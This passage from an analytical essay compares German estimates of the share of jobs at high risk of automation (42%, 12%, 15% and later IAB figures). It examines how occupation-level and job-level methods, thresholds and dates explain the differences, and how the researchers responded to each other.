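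Nedelkoska and Quintini also tested the robustness of their method on national data from Germany and the United Kingdom. In the German data, they found that work had shifted away from occupations with many manual tasks. They also found that social and analytical tasks had become more important, both within occupations and because occupations that rely on them had grown.

In all three studies, the researchers could not check their predictions against a judgement about an actual job. They fitted their models to scores or labels that described whole occupations, so a bookkeeper who negotiated all day had the same scores or label as one who never spoke to anybody. The models give the two different predictions only because negotiating is more common in occupations that scored low. Bonin and colleagues suggested that future surveys should ask experts about tasks instead of occupations, which is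 close to what the coders did for Dengler and Matthes's report, published eight months later.

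## Why the German shares differ, and what Matthes has said about it

Bonin and colleagues published the 42% and the 12% in the same report, using the same expert judgements, time horizon and country, so the gap of 30 percentage points must come mainly from the step from occupations to individual jobs. The gap between their 42% and the 15% of Dengler and Matthes needs a different explanation, because both figures come from scores for whole occupations.

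### Why 15% and not 42%

The two teams applied their 70% thresholds to different things, but this difference should have made Dengler and Matthes's share the larger one. Frey and Osborne's rule was to label an occupation automatable only if machines could do all its tasks, whereas IAB puts an occupation in the high-risk group if machines can do more than 70% of them. If machines can do eight of an occupation's ten core tasks, IAB would score it 80% and count everyone in it, while an expert who followed Frey and Osborne's rule would have to label it 0. IAB's share would probably have been above 42% if its coders and the experts in Oxford had agreed about every task, so they must have disagreed a great deal about what machines can do.

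The estimates differ partly because IAB's coders considered only machines ready for regular use in 2013, while Frey and Osborne looked a decade or two ahead. By the 2022 round, IAB's share had reached 38%. This suggests that a large part of the original gap came from the difference in dates, but it doesn't prove that the 42% was right, since the two high-risk groups may contain quite different occupations.

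Frey and Osborne and the IAB coders also treated doubtful tasks in opposite ways. Frey and Osborne assumed that their engineering bottlenecks would resist automation, which, as Bonin and colleagues point out, meant assuming that machines could do everything else. IAB's coders counted a task as automatable only if they found a machine or algorithm that already did it. So a task that involves no bottleneck, but that no existing machine performs, counts towards automation in Frey and Osborne's method and against it in IAB's. Bonin and colleagues suspected that the list of bottlenecks was incomplete, because experts tend to underrate how much work depends on flexibility, judgement and common sense.

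Waiters are a good example. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) recall that their experts had judged waiters not automatable, but their model classed them as automatable because their tasks resembled those of other automatable occupations. They think the 2016 opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, proved the model right. That conclusion seems premature. Eatsa shows that some customers are happy to do without a waiter, not that a machine can do everything a waiter does in an ordinary restaurant.

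The effect of using German data is harder to isolate. Dengler and Matthes changed the country, the date and the rule for judging tasks all at once, so their result can't show how Frey and Osborne's experts would have judged German job descriptions.

The population covered matters less. IAB counts only employees subject to social insurance, while the job-level studies cover employed people more generally. If IAB had added two million civil servants, none of them in a high-risk occupation, its high-risk share would have dropped from 15% to 14%. That one-point drop is trivial compared with the gap between 15% and 42%, but it is a third of the gap between 15% and 12%.

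The mix of occupations can shift the share much further. *Relevanz der Digitalisierung für die Bundesländer* (Buch, Dengler and Matthes, June 2016) applied the national scores to each German state. The high-risk share ranged from 8% in Berlin, where 8% of employees worked in manufacturing, to 20% in Saarland, where 26% did. A survey sample with slightly too many or too few factory workers could therefore easily move a national estimate by a point or two.

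### Does variation within occupations explain the 12%?

Arntz and colleagues attribute the low job-level shares to variation within occupations. Variation alone would not necessarily lower the shares, because it moves people across the high-risk threshold in both directions.

Suppose two occupations have 100 people each, one scored 80% and the other 60%. Counting by occupation puts 100 of the 200 people at high risk. Now suppose that in each occupation half the people have jobs that match the occupation's score, a quarter have jobs that score 20 points lower, and a quarter have jobs that score 20 points higher. In the first occupation, 25 people drop to 60% and leave the high-risk group. In the second, 25 people rise to 80% and join it, so the total is still 100.

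Variation within occupations lowers the share only if it puts more people below the 70% line than above it. This could happen if many occupations scored just over 70%, but the best-known examples scored much higher. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks 98%. If that is the average of the individual clerks' probabilities, at most one clerk in 15 can have a job that scores 70% or less, because each such job is at least 30 points short of 100% and the average shortfall is only 2 points. For retail salespeople, who scored 92%, the limit is about 27%. So variation alone would leave most people in these occupations at high risk, and most could fall below the line only if the average itself were too high.

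That may well be true, since bookkeeping clerks and salespeople have so much contact with other people. But it would mean that Frey and Osborne misjudged these occupations, which is a different explanation from variation within them.

There is also a statistical reason for low job-level shares, which has nothing to do with machines. Suppose that 50 workers are in occupations scored 95% and another 50 are in occupations scored 5%. The researchers don't use the occupations to make their predictions. They ask each worker only whether the job often involves persuading people, and then give everyone with the same answer the same score, the average for that group. The result depends on how closely the answers go together with the occupations:

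| Invented example | Weak link | Strong link |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in 95% occupations who rarely persuade | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Workers in 5% occupations who rarely persuade | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Predicted score for those who rarely persuade | 59% | 86% |
| Predicted score for those who often persuade | 41% | 14% |
| Workers above 70% | 0 | 50 |

With the weak link, no workers are in the high-risk group, although half are in occupations scored 95%. A predicted score of 59% here means only that the researchers can't tell which kind of occupation the worker is in, not that a machine could do 59% of the job or that the job is safer than the occupation.

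Because the numbers are invented, they show that this can happen but not how much of the drop from 42% to 12% it explains. The ZEW study is probably closer to the weak link than the strong one, since Bonin and colleagues found no clear relationship between tasks and scores in their data. They also noticed that their job-level scores clustered in the middle, which they attributed to people in high-scoring occupations doing interactive tasks. But a regression that predicts poorly also makes very high and very low scores rarer. When they calculated their 42%, they had rejected using the median of each occupation's possible scores because medians have the same effect.

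Pulling scores towards the middle explains only part of the difference. It empties the top band but doesn't change the average, which is 50% in both columns of the table. In the American data, the average seems to have fallen as well. Frey and Osborne had 47% of employment above a score of 70% and 19% between 30% and 70%. Their average must therefore have been at least 39%, the figure if everyone were at the very bottom of their band, and it would have been about 54% if everyone were in the middle. Arntz and colleagues report an average of 38%.

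So something also lowered all the scores, and the sample may be part of the reason. Arntz and colleagues left Russia out of their study because the Russians who had answered all the relevant questions were not representative of the rest. Other countries' samples could have a milder version of the same problem, but this is a guess.

### Frey and Osborne's reply

Osborne and Frey answered the job-level studies in April 2018. They conceded that their own method ignored variation within occupations, and that using data on individuals had its merits. But they thought such variation probably mattered little. They argued that a taxi driver's or cashier's job is much the same everywhere, and found it hard to believe that differences between lorry drivers could explain the gap between their 47% and the OECD's 14%. They asked the OECD to publish how the scores were distributed within each occupation.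 Frey also told the New Statesman that the OECD did not show "a single plot or figure" on the key argument of its paper.

This request is reasonable, and such a table would probably settle more than further argument about the headline figures. If the OECD's lorry drivers ranged from 20% to 95%, variation would be a serious explanation for the low share. If nearly all of them scored between 50% and 65%, the low share would have more to do with the model. However, Osborne and Frey picked convenient examples, because jobs probably vary less among drivers or cashiers than among managers or office clerks.

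They also argue that firms can remove the variation. Farm labourers in 1900 did slightly different tasks depending on soil and weather, but in rich countries nearly all farms eventually adopted the tractor. An employer who wants to use a machine may simplify the work until the machine can do it. This is a good objection to treating today's mix of tasks as permanent protection, and it also applies to IAB's scores, which treat each occupation's requirements as fixed. But reorganisation can also help workers. Arntz and colleagues cite research by the economist Alexandra Spitz-Oener, who found that most of the adjustment to earlier computers came from people changing tasks within their occupations.

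Osborne and Frey were harsher about Arntz and colleagues' use of personal characteristics. They wrote that, by the study's logic, a female taxi driver with a PhD would be less likely to lose her work to a self-driving car than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. They suggested that the OECD's 2018 study found a larger share of jobs at high risk because it left such variables out. That is plausible, though the OECD study made several other changes too. Osborne and Frey were unfair to say that Arntz and colleagues did not take a task-based approach, since 25 of the variables are tasks.

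Their last argument was that their model was more accurate. When they held back some of the experts' labels and used the model to predict them, its predictions were better than those from the OECD's linear model. They took this as grounds for trusting their many scores near 0% and 100%. But their model predicted each occupation's label from the occupation's average characteristics, whereas the OECD's had to predict it from the answers of individual workers. Those answers differ within an occupation while the label stays the same, so worse predictions are to be expected from the OECD's model. The test shows which model better reproduces the experts' view of occupations, but not which is right about a particular bookkeeper.

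Still, the comparison is a reason to be cautious about middling scores. Osborne and Frey point out that the median job in the OECD's 2018 study scored 48%. Many jobs with middling scores could be close to 50% simply because the survey questions provide too little information about them.

### What Matthes has said about the other figures

Matthes and Dengler made their main objections in the brief of 14 December 2015, which criticised the direct transfer of American scores to Germany. They cited ING's 59% and the ZEW's 42% and gave several reasons to distrust such figures. The two countries have different mixes of occupations. German vocational training creates distinctions among mid-level workers that hardly exist in America, where most high-school leavers work in jobs that require no formal vocational training. Researchers had also struggled to establish whether occupations were equivalent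 even within Europe, so Dengler and Matthes thought it extremely unlikely that German and American task profiles matched closely enough.

The difference in the mix of occupations is a weak objection to the transfers, because ING and the ZEW applied the scores to German employment figures. The other two objections are stronger. If a German machine operator has had three years of training and an American one three weeks, the same score could easily be wrong for one of them.

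Eight months before Dengler and Matthes published their study, Bonin and colleagues at ZEW wrote in a footnote that if German and American jobs differed greatly, only a direct measurement for Germany could solve the problem. Dengler and Matthes used nearly the same words to introduce their own measure, which they described as the first estimate made directly for Germany.

Dengler and Matthes did not mention the 12% in the brief, which is strange because Bonin and colleagues presented the 42% as a simplified first step and the 12% as the more realistic result. Dengler and Matthes had evidently read the report, since they cited it several times. A reader of the brief alone would think that the ZEW's answer for Germany was 42%. Dengler left the same impression in *The impacts of digitalisation on the working environment* (2016), a paper she wrote without Matthes for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation.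 She listed the ZEW study next to ING's as a transfer of the American scores and said that such studies often find similarly high values.

In June 2016, about a month after the OECD published the paper by Arntz and colleagues, Matthes cited its 12% in a brief on the German states written with Buch and colleagues. They contrasted studies that found half or more of all jobs in danger with studies predicting that most occupations would keep some tasks that are hard to automate. They put their own 15% in the second group, along with the job-level estimates of 12% from the ZEW and OECD papers.

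However, the comparison was loosely worded. Buch and colleagues described both the 12% and the 15% as shares of employees affected by high substitution potentials, although the ZEW and OECD researchers had not calculated substitution potentials. They also wrote that, in Frey and Osborne's assessment, a substitution potential above 70% meant a very high risk, but Frey and Osborne had not proposed a threshold for the proportion of tasks. Dengler and Matthes had made a similar mistake in 2015, when they called the American 47%, a share of employment, an automation probability.

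Matthes and Dengler made their most confident statement later, in *The impacts of digital transformation on the labour market* (Dengler and Matthes 2018), a journal article that appeared in December 2018. According to IAB's summary of the article, earlier studies "have clearly overestimated" the likelihood of automation because they did not focus on single activities. The summary gives the proportion of employees at risk as 15%, whereas others expected half of all workplaces to disappear over ten to twenty years.

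This conclusion is too strong. A count of what machines could do in 2013 can't show that a forecast for 2023 or 2033 was too high. The focus on single activities can't explain the low figure either, since IAB used the same method for its later, much higher figures. The 15% was also out of date when the article came out, because Dengler and Matthes had raised their estimate to 25% earlier that year.

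### Do the 12% and the 15% confirm each other?

Arntz and colleagues at ZEW also welcomed the agreement, calling their German results "comparable" to Dengler and Matthes's 15% and noting that the IAB researchers had used a different approach. When two independent methods give nearly the same answer, both normally become more credible, but here that would require them to be measuring the same thing.

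The reasons for the two low figures are incompatible. Arntz and colleagues say their share is low, at 12%, because they allow for differences between people in the same occupation. Dengler and Matthes ignore those differences and still get 15%, so their result can't support that explanation. At most it supports the vaguer idea that 42% was too high for the technology of 2013.

The second similarity Arntz and colleagues saw is that Dengler and Matthes also found a moderately two-humped distribution. The resemblance is weak. In the IAB data, the ten-point bands with the most employees are 20% to 30% (4.4 million) and 50% to 60% (4.9 million). Frey and Osborne's humps are at the two ends of the scale, and Arntz and colleagues' own job-level scores had moved away from the ends.

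The agreement also depends on the threshold for high risk. At 70%, Dengler and Matthes put 15% of employees above the threshold, and Nedelkoska and Quintini put 18% of jobs above it. At 50%, the shares are 40% and 54%, a gap of 14 percentage points.

IAB's later figures also suggest that its share and the 12% measure different things. The 12% builds on judgements about the next decade or two, so it should cover at least the period up to 2023. If both measured the same thing, IAB should have found no more than about 12% by then, but it found 25% for 2016 and 38% for 2022. The closeness of the 12% to IAB's initial 15% looks mostly like a coincidence of timing. Had Dengler and Matthes started one round later, the comparison would have been between 12% and 25%, and probably nobody would have called the two figures comparable.

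IAB's share could rise because its coders reassess the technology every three years. The three job-level estimates can't rise in this way, because they all rest on experts' judgments of 70 occupations from around 2013, which a newer survey of workers would not change. Between 2019 and 2022, IAB's scores rose most in expert occupations, the group with the lowest scores in every round. This differs from the two waves of automation that Frey and Osborne expected. As Bonin and colleagues describe them, machines would first take over the occupations with high scores, and would reach those with low scores only after engineers had overcome the bottlenecks.

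The social bottleneck is now a particularly weak assumption. In 2016, Arntz and colleagues listed persuading, negotiating and caring for others among the tasks likely to remain human "even in the long run". Language models can now argue a case and adapt it to the person they are talking to. This doesn't make every negotiator replaceable, since people may want a human who can be held to an agreement. But it is no longer safe to lower a job's score, as the ZEW model does, just because the worker spends a lot of time influencing people.

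New expert labels would help, but they would not necessarily raise the job-level share. Experts today might well label more occupations automatable. However, if those occupations were less alike in the tasks PIAAC covers, the regression would predict the labels even less accurately. More scores would then fall in the middle, and the share above 70% could drop even though machines could do more.
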